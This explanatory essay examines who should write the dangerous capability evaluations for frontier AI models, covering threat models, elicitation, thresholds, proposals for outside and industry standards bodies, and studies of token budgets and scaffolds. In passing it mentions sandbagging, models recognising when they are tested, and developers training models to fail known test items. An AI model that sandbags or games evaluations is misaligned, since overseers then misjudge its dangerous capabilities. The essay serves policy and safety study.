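# Should AI developers help write the dangerous capability evaluations their models are graded on?

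## What a dangerous capability evaluation consists of, and who writes each part

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run these tests during development and before release. A model's abilities emerge from training instead of being built in one at a time, so developers learn what it can do only by testing it, "and sometimes not even then" (Barnett and Thiergart, *Declare and Justify*, 2024).

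Each of the three companies has published a safety framework, a document listing the capabilities it treats as dangerous and the steps it will take when a model has them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical, which are levels of capability that require stronger safeguards or a halt. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate attacks from start to finish against reasonably well defended targets. OpenAI may not release such a model without safeguards against misuse. A model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well defended real-world systems and write working attacks on them without human help. Such a model needs safeguards even during development, which must stop until OpenAI has specified them.

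On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, the upper threshold in its framework. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which Axios noted could delay the release in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). After more tests, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, which it described in a *Safety overview* (2026). OpenAI had written the threshold and run the first tests, and its framework gave it the authority to judge the results. Its conclusion was inconvenient for the company, so the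 case doesn't show a developer grading itself leniently.

### The threat model and the tasks

Barnett and Thiergart describe the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators list the ways a model could cause harm, design tasks that stand in for those harms, try to get the model to do the tasks, and, if the model succeeds, trigger some action, such as withholding it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, also includes the method of elicitation and the criteria for assessment in an evaluation's development. Dividing an evaluation further, into seven parts, makes it easier to see who decides what. The parts are the threat model, the tasks, the elicitation, the scoring, the threshold, the reading of the result and the report.

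Suppose a developer has trained a new model and wants to know whether criminals could use it to break into hospital networks and demand a ransom. The evaluation starts with a threat model, which describes who might do what harm and with what resources. One author might describe a lone beginner with a laptop and a thousand dollars to spend on computing, while another might describe a gang of ten with years of experience in network security. To test for the gang, testers must give the model better tools, more time and expert help, and they should expect higher scores. Testers won't test for a threat that nobody writes down. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators working with specialists may be able to cover the routes that human attackers would find. They see no comparable way to cover a model that acts on its own, since it might notice routes that people have missed.

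The developer cannot test the model by having it attack a real hospital, so someone has to write proxy tasks. This evaluation has forty, all set in a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. Failure on these tasks is reassuring only if a model that cannot do them also cannot carry out a real attack, and whoever writes the tasks can unintentionally make that untrue. If all forty require the model to reverse-engineer the software of obscure medical devices, it may fail every one and still be able to break into a hospital's network with a stolen password.

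People who write real tests have to decide whether to use public tasks, which may be in a model's training data and so inflate its score. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of writing attacks for known flaws. To reduce the risk of contamination, OpenAI also made an internal test from recently disclosed, serious vulnerabilities, and during that test Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. Test writers also have to decide whether to plant a way in. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, planted none in Zero Energy, the simulated company network it used in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The network's design had been through a security review, and a model had to find a path that nobody had put there on purpose.

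### Elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on how the testers set it to work. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. Under-elicitation means doing too little of this, whatever the motive, so that the score understates what the model can do.

The easiest thing for testers to adjust is the prompt, the written instruction. They may simply state the task, or they may ask the model to reason step by step before it acts (chain-of-thought prompting). The scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, takes more work. A language model on its own only returns text. A scaffold runs the commands the model writes, feeds the output back to it and keeps its notes, so the model can probe the hospital network, see which machines respond and try something else.

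Testers also decide how many attempts the model gets. Suppose the model breaks into a server in 5% of its attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will nearly always record a failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for ten attempts and 92% for fifty. A criminal can also try fifty times, at least where a failed attempt does not set off an alarm. Testers also set a computing budget, which limits how long the model may work or how much text it may produce. A model that needs six hours to map the network will score zero if the test stops after one hour.

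Two other methods change the model itself. The first is fine-tuning, which is further training, for instance on worked examples of similar tasks. It matters most when the developer plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone could then train it further. The second is to test a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Testers want one because a refusal scores the same as a failure, even though an attacker may find a prompt that gets around the refusal. If the model's weights are secret, only the developer can supply a helpful-only version.

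In its framework, OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the most capable system settings and the best scaffolds available, and mentions fine-tuning if it will release the weights. It still treats any one round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. Developers have sometimes tested less thoroughly than this. Anthropic (2026) reports in the published history of its policy that an October 2024 review found some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting and best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts). Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, and said it had begun to track such gaps systematically.

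How much elicitation is enough depends on the threat. Barnett and Thiergart argue that for misuse, testers can keep an advantage over attackers because they can fine-tune the model and use a version without safety training, while the public can only use the finished product through a monitored connection. When a model might cause harm on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so testers have to come close to the true limit of what the model can do, even though it may be sandbagging, that is, deliberately underperforming on the test. Under OpenAI's framework, testers can respond to sandbagging by finding an elicitation method that overcomes it or by assuming a cautious upper bound for what the model would have scored without it.

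### From the score to the report

In the hospital test, the model made ten attempts at each of forty tasks, 400 in all. Sixty attempts (15%) succeeded, and they were spread over 22 tasks, so the model solved 55% of the tasks at least once. Both figures are correct, and whoever writes the scoring rules chooses which one counts. They also have to decide how to score partial success. The model may have reached the patient records but not the backup servers, or finished a task only after a tester gave it a hint.

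The threshold turns the score into a decision. If the developer has written that stronger safeguards are due at 50%, the first way of scoring leaves the model far below the line and the second puts it above. A cautious author might set the line at 30% and keep the difference as a safety margin, to allow for under-elicitation. It also matters whether the author fixes the number before or after seeing the results. OpenAI sets what it calls indicative thresholds in advance for its automated tests, as signs that a model may have reached the High or Critical level. These are separate from the levels themselves, which it defines in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has thresholds in words. One of them concerns models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic adds that it cannot yet give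 highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will show that a model has passed such a threshold. (The thresholds themselves have changed too: GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recalls that the first version tied each level to required safeguards, with a pause if they were not ready.)

Someone still has to interpret the score. Suppose the developer's staff discover that three of the 22 solved tasks were faulty and let the model skip straight to the answer. If they drop those tasks, the model has solved 19 of 37, just over half. If they count them as failures, it has solved 19 of 40, just under half. A low score needs even more interpretation, because the usual procedure assumes that if evaluators cannot make a model perform well on the proxy tasks, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state and defend that assumption. At OpenAI, the people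 who read the results may go beyond the indicative thresholds and use "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. They can use this discretion to correct for a faulty test, but also to explain away a worrying result.

The last part is the report, which determines how much of the evaluation outsiders can check. The hospital developer could publish one sentence stating that the model scored below the threshold, or it could also disclose the ten attempts, the time limit and the three faulty tasks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August is closer to the second. Its chapter on misaligned models has a section on limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the risk assessment. Anthropic's policy allows it to cut material from the public version for legal,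 commercial or safety reasons, but it must disclose that each cut exists.

### Who writes each piece at present

Developers write most of a dangerous capability evaluation. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders, must approve the threat models. OpenAI's staff develop the evaluations or adopt existing ones, and outside specialists contribute to some of them, including the questions on biological weapons, which domain experts developed. The Safety Advisory Group reads the results and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI last revised its framework for this process in April 2025. It is now rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

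Anthropic's arrangement is similar. Its own specialists assess the risks and draft the report, colleagues criticise the draft, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment too. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already just as risky, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, must also approve the report.

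The three frameworks are brief on outside testing. Anthropic's reports are to cover evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI will work with third parties "when available and feasible", but only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's current framework as using "external evaluations", again "as appropriate". Under such wording, the developer decides whether outsiders test the model, which outsiders do so, when, and with what access. Some laws and codes of practice now go further.

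Anthropic's one firmer rule requires it to obtain an outside review whenever a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust can also request a review at other times, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. The reviewers see the report with almost nothing removed and have 30 days to comment publicly. The policy asks them to judge the quality of Anthropic's reasoning but does not ask them to write or run tests.

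Outsiders also write and run their own tests. The non-profit METR mainly measures how well models carry out long tasks by themselves, and SecureBio, also a non-profit, works on biological risks. Charnock and colleagues found that most third-party evaluators have tested models through an API, which lets an outsider's software send prompts and receive answers. METR and SecureBio have sometimes had access to helpful-only models or others with the restrictions removed, and METR has also tested models that companies were using only internally. Governments have evaluators too. Barnett and Thiergart cite the testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, ran Zero Energy on three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and the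 two Astra models solved it.

In the Zero Energy test, the outsider wrote the tasks, ran the models and published the report on December 1, 2026, almost three months after GPT-6 Astra's release. It did not write the threshold that determines what OpenAI must do. Timing has often limited outside tests. Until recently, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Testing that late leaves them little time to learn how to get the model to perform at its best.

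Outside evaluators are getting more access to AI companies. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, testing the company's monitoring with access similar to that of its own staff. In July and August METR and Redwood Research, another outside research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident. Both visits concerned the companies' control of their internal AI agents, and neither was an evaluation of dangerous capabilities. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators again.

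### What "help write" can mean

People who ask whether developers should help write the tests may mean any of three kinds of help. The first is supplying knowledge. An engineer at the hospital developer could tell an outside tester that the model does much better when it keeps a file of notes and has six hours to work, or could hand over a helpful-only version. The tester can try the advice and see whether the score rises. The danger is that the engineer will leave out a useful tip, because the score will then be lower and the tester has no easy way to notice the omission.

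Choosing the tasks gives a developer a different kind of power over the result. After watching its model for months, the developer knows roughly where it is strong, and could fill the list of forty with tasks the model does badly. Each task might be reasonable on its own, and even good elicitation could not make up for the tasks left out. Setting the threshold requires less knowledge of the model. It depends on how much risk other people should have to bear, and skill with prompts doesn't qualify an engineer to decide that.

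A developer could therefore do the first without the second or third, though the three will not always be easy to separate. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that developing, conducting and interpreting an evaluation can overlap. Elicitation by hand often takes many rounds of trial on the particular model, so the people who develop the method may need as much access as those who run the test, and a reader who does not know how a test was developed may misread its result. The engineer who points out that three of the forty tasks are faulty is supplying knowledge, but the advice also changes the list of tasks and, with a threshold of 50%, can change the verdict.

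## Three answers: developers write the tests, outsiders write them, or the work is divided

Under all three main answers, outsiders should have some part in testing and developers should share what they know. The answers differ on who should write the evaluation that determines whether a model needs stronger safeguards or can be released.

### Developers write the tests

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry group that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft set up, made the developers' case in a report on third-party assessments. The report describes a company's own teams assessing the model, with outside assessments that "complement – but do not replace" that work.

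The argument rests mainly on developers' knowledge of their models. The people who trained a model have watched it for months, and the Forum credits them with "deep knowledge of their systems and development processes". If the imagined test of ransom attacks on hospitals leaves out a piece of software that the model uses unusually well, the score will be too low, and the developer's engineers are most likely to notice.

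Developers also have the model before anyone else. In an earlier report, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) described threat modelling as an iterative process that developers usually carry out with specialists in the field. A team inside the company can write a task, try it on an early version of the model, find the wording confusing and run a clearer version of the task the next day. An outsider who gets only the finished model can do little of this.

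Testing is also expensive. The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating a large set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and that inventing new ones takes more. Developers already have the computers and staff, and they stand to profit from the model. Thurnherr and colleagues, who favour dividing the work, accept that there is a case for making companies bear most of the expense, but add that it is riskier to let them do the evaluating as well.

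The last part of the case is security. A serious test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen contains questions and answers that would be useful to someone trying to do so. Testers may also need a helpful-only model, which a criminal would like to have. Every extra organisation that holds this material is another place it could be stolen from. The Forum would therefore give outsiders only the information they need. Some of what it wants to protect is commercial, though, and a leak of training data would probably hurt the company more than the public.

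The Forum adds that few outside organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, and that few people combine skill in elicitation with, say, training in virology. The field also has no agreed technical standards, which makes one evaluator's results hard to compare with another's. The Forum makes an exception for highly specialised or classified subjects, where developers may lack the necessary data or expertise.

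But a developer gains when its test finds little, so the Forum proposes that outsiders check the developer's work. In the hospital test, one outsider could repeat some of the 400 attempts to see whether about 15% still succeed. A second could judge whether the forty tasks resemble real attacks, and a third could judge whether the results support the company's conclusion that the model is safe to release. The Forum thinks repeat runs help most when a result is surprising or close to a threshold. It also lists faults that reviewers can catch, such as a hacking exercise that measures skill at puzzles, or a report that treats a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

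Checks like these should catch a good deal of careless or slanted reporting. They do less about the scope of the test, because the reviewers work within the developer's framework "rather than proposing new approaches". Reviewers may notice a gap in coverage, but they start from the developer's account of who might do what harm. The Forum also lets developers decide when to bring reviewers in and how far the review should go. It does describe assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods, and mentions METR's tests of whether models can do AI research by themselves, but the developer still makes the decision that those test results inform.

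### Developers write the tests together

A single company has less control over the tests if the whole industry writes them. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for the most capable models. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, oversees it.

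The new body would likewise get most of its money from industry, so that it could hire leading researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the American market.

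Hassabis would have developers help write these tests, but only at first. The body would begin by developing evaluations "in consultation with" the leading companies and update them perhaps every quarter. Eventually, though he sets no date, it should be able to write held-out tests, which it keeps from the companies, without their help. His proposal starts near the Forum's position and ends close to the view that outsiders should write the tests.

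The reason he gives for the change is overfitting, where a model does well on particular questions without having the general ability they are meant to measure. He doesn't mention bias. Tests of dangerous capabilities can have the opposite problem, because a developer that knew the questions could train its model to fail or refuse those questions while leaving the underlying ability intact.

The proposal soon found support. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), Hassabis said that the heads of the other major companies broadly agreed with it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed the plan, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk had called it thoughtful. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a stricter system,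 run by a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from the start to block a model's release.

Critics doubt that an industry can police itself, and they use FINRA as evidence. FINRA has the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". Kahn cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, a firm that advises on securities lawsuits, which found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, but FINRA gave it to none in the first year. Something similar could happen with AI tests. Companies that compete for customers may still all prefer a high threshold, and a committee of rivals would not correct for that.

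Defenders can answer that companies would help write the tests only temporarily and that independent experts would sit on the board from the beginning. The strength of this answer depends on whether the temporary stage ends. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, understood the pragmatic case for starting with a voluntary scheme but wanted a clear plan for making it mandatory, as well as independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

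Since then the government's part in the plan has shrunk. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. They decided to go ahead without it and hoped to start by early 2027. 李 wrote in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the working group had not decided whether the new body would run capability tests itself. It might only set rules for other testers and certify auditors, which would leave open who writes the tests.

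Developers could also use their expertise to test one another's models. Musk has proposed that leading American and Chinese companies do this before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). A rival has the necessary skills and no wish to make the model look good, but it may have a commercial reason to find fault. Few companies would want to give a competitor an unreleased model.

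### Outsiders write the tests

Many people think AI companies shouldn't write the tests for their own models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, complain that the companies "set their own rules and grade their own homework". Kalkar and colleagues also explain that outside grading would not be enough, because companies hold the data, logs and models that any evaluation needs. The companies can therefore largely dictate what evaluators assess, who runs the tests and what the public hears. Even an honest and skilled outside evaluator may spend its time answering a question that the developer chose. Such a system "can appear formally independent while conducting evaluation largely on developers' terms".

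Their example is a draft bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress. Under it, they write, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control over a model, meaning an event that could kill 50 or more people or cause $1 billion in damage. Evaluators could follow that definition carefully and never test for an attack that would kill ten people.

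Kalkar and colleagues want evaluations to cover everyday harms as well as dangerous capabilities. A reader who cares only about catastrophes can still accept their point, because the power to define the risk also exists within a catastrophic threat model. If the developer gets to decide that the hospital attacker is a lone beginner rather than an experienced gang, it has lowered the score before anyone runs a test. Kalkar and colleagues consider shared authorship dangerous because a developer needs only one vote at the right moment to define the risk.

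They would divide authority among several bodies. Lawmakers would decide which risks and uses call for an independent evaluation, and standards organisations would specify what evaluators test against. An independent verification organisation, a licensed body of experts, would then write a plan that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence it needs. It would record the plan before testing and have to justify any later change. Companies would pay into a common fund but could not choose their evaluator. Regulators and courts, among others, would decide what the findings mean for releasing or using the system.

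Developers would still have a role. They would have to hand over technical documents and records of their own tests, and let evaluators interview staff. When the fund invited bids for an evaluation, companies could give technical input on the invitation but not vote on who won. If a company objected to a request for information, it could propose an alternative, and an arbitrator would decide. An evaluator that still lacked what it needed could report "insufficient evidence" as its finding, so that a company could not pass by withholding information.

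In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue for outside tests on the grounds that "developers alone are simply inadequate at fully understanding the technology", especially its risks. Even a scrupulous company has a limited staff, who tend to have similar backgrounds and training. Thousands of outsiders are willing to look for problems, and some will think of things that the company's employees would not. Outsiders without commercial ties to the company also have less reason to keep quiet about what they find. Bommasani and colleagues compare AI with the energy industry, where companies did not fully share their climate change research with policymakers or the public. They suggest that independent assessment could have supplied the missing evidence.

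They recommend a policy of "trust but verify", which leaves room for developers to contribute because they have distinctive expertise, but requires that others be able to check their claims. The concern about blind spots and the concern about self-interest lead to different policies. If any one group will miss things, a developer can be a useful author as long as it is one of several. But when the worry is that the developer wants a low score, adding more authors helps only if the developer cannot outvote or steer them.

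American states have begun to pass laws on outside evaluation. Kalkar and colleagues describe a California law of September 2026 that lets organisations earn official status as verifiers but does not require developers to use one. Illinois will require the largest developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

The weak point of this position is elicitation. Outsiders who don't know how to get a model to perform at its best will record low scores, which a self-interested developer would want. Keeping the developer out could then make a dangerous model look safe. Kalkar and colleagues admit that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff and the evaluators they hire. Many of the institutions in their plan do not exist yet. Evaluators will also have to work fast, because the leading companies release a new model about every two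 months on average.

They reply that these shortages are temporary. Governments can invest in training and certification, license each evaluator only for the kinds of work it can do well, and phase in stricter requirements as methods improve. Meanwhile the law can compel companies to share information, though this works better when a company refuses to give information than when nobody requests it. An evaluator who does not know that the model does much better with a file of notes will not request that information. Interviews might reveal it, but only if the developer's staff choose to mention it.

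### Dividing the work

Thurnherr and colleagues do not think one kind of organisation should write every test. In a January 2025 memo, they ask who is capable of developing a particular evaluation, and then which of the capable candidates should do it. Several of the memo's writers worked for organisations that build evaluations themselves, including Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British government's AI institute.

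They consider four ways to develop an evaluation. A government institute can do everything itself, which gives it independence and access to secrets but costs a lot. It can work with contracted experts, who add specialised knowledge but make coordination somewhat harder. Governments or companies can give grants to third parties, which lets several groups try different approaches and repeat one another's work but gives the public body less control over quality. Finally, AI companies can develop evaluations, either voluntarily or because the law requires it. This is cheap and draws on a great deal of expertise, but it creates a conflict of interest.

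The memo lists eight criteria for choosing among them, though its abstract says nine. Four concern the risk. Two of these are how rare the expertise is and whether the work requires classified information. Another is whether the harm could come soon, with no adequate test yet available, in which case Thurnherr and colleagues would give the job to whoever is quickest. The last is how bad the harm would be. The worse it is, the more it matters that the people writing the test want to prevent it. Where companies and third parties both have other incentives, governments should do more.

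The other four criteria concern the method of testing. One is how much access to the model a test's author needs, which varies widely. Someone can write biology questions without seeing a particular model, but elicitation by hand requires access to it. If the developer will publish the weights, an author may also need to fine-tune the model. Thurnherr and colleagues also consider cost, the technical skill required, and how easily a public body could verify that the finished test works.

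They then rule out candidates who lack the necessary expertise, clearance, access or money. Among the rest, they ask who would produce an effective test fastest and who is independent enough, given how important it is to prevent the harm. If a candidate's interests conflict with the public's, they also ask whether a public body would find out that the test was no good, and how long that would take.

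The process gives different results for two tests that both concern very serious harm. One is a virology test whose questions depend on classified knowledge, which resembles an example in the memo's appendix. The other measures whether a model can automate AI research. Thurnherr and colleagues do not work through a case like the second, but their criteria fit it well enough.

| Criterion | Virology test with classified knowledge | Test of automated AI research |
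|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Government specialists in biological weapons | Mostly researchers at the AI companies |
| Sensitive information | State secrets | Companies' private code and training methods |
| Urgency | High if models may soon be able to help | High if models already do much of the research |
| Incentive to prevent the harm | Strongest in government | Weak in a company that wants faster research |
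| Access to the model | Extensive | Extensive, including unreleased models |
| Cost | Scarce specialists and secure facilities | Large amounts of computing power |
| Skill in the method | Elicitation | Elicitation and the running of AI experiments |
| Ease of verification | Hard for anyone without clearance | Hard for anyone outside the company |

In the virology case, the first step almost decides who should write the questions. Some people in private companies have security clearances, but Thurnherr and colleagues say that large-scale work with classified material is difficult in the private sector and, in some areas, impossible with the most sensitive material. Only a government body, perhaps with cleared contractors, can write the questions. It is also the most suitable author because the potential harm is enormous and falls on the public. The government still needs the model and some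 idea of how to make it perform well, but the developer can supply both without seeing the questions.

Most tests of biological risk are not like this. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against exaggerating the need for secrecy, since an evaluator can learn a lot by testing how well a model explains laboratory methods and solves routine problems. To study whether published information from a model helps people develop a biological weapon, they would fund several third parties to write tests and possibly require companies to write some too. Two evaluations of the same danger could therefore have quite different authors.

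For automated AI research, the first step favours the developer, which has the unreleased model, the researchers and the computing power. METR also has experience with such tests, but needs access. A government institute would probably have to work on the company's premises. In the second step, the developer is likely to be the fastest author but the least independent, because a high score could require it to add safeguards or stop.

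The choice depends on whether a public body could detect a bad test. A company might write tasks that a capable model fails for trivial reasons, such as a missing software library. METR may find the fault within days if it can run the tasks and read the records, but the fault may go unnoticed for a year if the tasks use private code that no outsider can see. The developer could write the test under a legal duty to document it fully, or METR could write it on the company's systems with help from its engineers. The memo allows for either arrangement but has no rule for choosing between them.

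A sceptic could object that this process rewards companies for secrecy, because a developer that hires most of the experts and refuses access to everyone else will look like the only capable author. Thurnherr and colleagues reply that capability can change. Governments can build expertise over time, require companies to give particular evaluators access, or negotiate access on the evaluators' behalf. They can also make companies register their internal tests in advance and report how they developed them. If governments do none of this, the objection stands, because sorting by present ability will leave most of the work with those who already do it.

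The criteria also have no weights, and Thurnherr and colleagues say they did not intend a detailed algorithm. In practice, whoever assigned the tests would therefore have much of the power. Two officials could agree about every row of the table and still assign the research test to different authors, because one worried more about delay and the other about bias.

### Where the answers part

Much of the disagreement depends on facts that researchers can investigate. Outsiders lose little by working without the developer if expert elicitation raises a model's score only slightly, or if they are already good at it. But if elicitation makes a large difference and developers know far more about it, an evaluation written without them may mostly measure the evaluators' inexperience. The case for keeping developers away from thresholds and verdicts depends on whether they have used their discretion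 in their own favour. OpenAI's decision about Astra went against its own interest, but it is a single case.

Accepting a developer's help is also less risky if outsiders can tell a model that can't do a task from one that hasn't been set up properly, because they will then notice when the developer holds back useful advice. Drug companies have helped design the trials of their own products for decades, so medicine offers a much longer record of what happens when the party with the most to gain helps choose the test.

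Outside authorship will achieve little if evaluators need the developers' money and goodwill to stay in business. Held-out test suites might keep a developer from preparing its model for the graded tasks, if the tasks stay secret and remain good measures of the danger. Dividing the work can succeed only if an outside evaluator can get the developer's help with elicitation without letting the developer influence the tasks or the verdict.

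## How much a score depends on elicitation, and who knows how to do it

The case for developer-written tests is weaker if outsiders can get a model to perform as well as its developer can. Some of the most thorough recent measurements of how much elicitation can change a score come from outsiders at the AI Security Institute (AISI).

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied what happens when a model gets more inference compute, the computing power it uses while working on a task. They measured it in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes. Their main experiment tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks: two of software engineering and one each of mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge across many subjects. They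 then added results AISI had already collected on two hacking tests, which brought the number of models to 12.

In the main experiment, every model worked in the same plain scaffold, a loop in which it reasons, acts and reads the result. The researchers loosened three limits that evaluators often keep tight. They raised the token budget to between ten and several hundred times the usual minimum. When a model had filled most of its working memory, the scaffold replaced the earlier text with a summary so the model could continue. The model could also submit up to 999 answers to the same task instead of one. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts it was told whether each answer was right, and in the other five it was told only that the answer had been received.

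The gains below are averages over the six models and both kinds of attempt. They are measured from the top of the usual range of budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 |
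| TerminalBench (software) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 (on its own scale) |

Scores on two benchmarks rose by about 12 points, while scores on the others barely changed. Neither large gain is precise, because their margins of error are nearly as wide as the gains and the mathematics test had only twelve tasks. The software gains look small partly because some evaluators already allow token budgets close to those in the study. Raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased success on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*.

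Larger budgets also helped with hacking. On 71 capture-the-flag puzzles, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. The Decoder reports that models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens. The other hacking test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that no model was capable of the attack.

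### Why a fixed budget is harder on newer models

Suppose an old model solves ten of the forty hospital tasks with a million tokens per task, and eleven with fifty million. Its successor solves fourteen with the smaller budget and thirty with the larger one. A test capped at a million tokens per task would show an improvement of four tasks instead of nineteen.

McFadyen and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. As the token budget grew on FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early, while most of the later ones kept solving more problems. Newer models improved mainly in reach (the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts) and reliability (how often it solves the tasks within its reach). They did not consistently need fewer tokens. A tight token cap therefore cuts off attempts at the long, hard tasks on which newer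 models outperform older ones.

A larger token budget can reveal more capability only if the test contains tasks that the model can't solve with a smaller one. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest exercises in its set of narrow hacking tasks with a budget of just 2.5 million tokens. A larger budget could have revealed little more on those exercises, and AISI would have needed harder ones.

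Some scores in the inference-compute study are generous because an attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model had no way to identify it. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in those attempts, scores fell on most benchmarks. The rule suits hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked, but it suits virology less well, because someone with twelve suggestions for growing a virus may not know which to trust.

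An evaluator doesn't need a developer's secrets to copy any of this, but it does need enough money for the tokens. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately used simple methods and treat their results as a lower bound on what better elicitation could achieve.

Even with a larger budget, an evaluator may not know which scaffold to use. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI through three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants on tasks that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. One scaffold was the plain loop, another had the model write a plan and then carry it out, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater that checked progress. On the harder tasks, after Starace excluded runs affected by a software fault, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points more with its best scaffold than with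 its worst. For GPT-5.5 the difference was only 6 points.

Starace, an independent researcher, had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder tasks the strongest Anthropic model gained the most from a structured one. The scaffold with three roles beat the plain loop for Claude models but not for the others. Part of the difference may come from the tools, because the plain loop used the web differently. Still, knowing which scaffold suits which model is evidently useful. A developer may learn this while building the model, but Starace learned a good deal about it by trying three scaffolds.

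### What the experiments of 2024 found

The models in these experiments are several generations old, so the scores are out of date. But the experiments are still useful because they help separate what the developer contributed from what other people could add.

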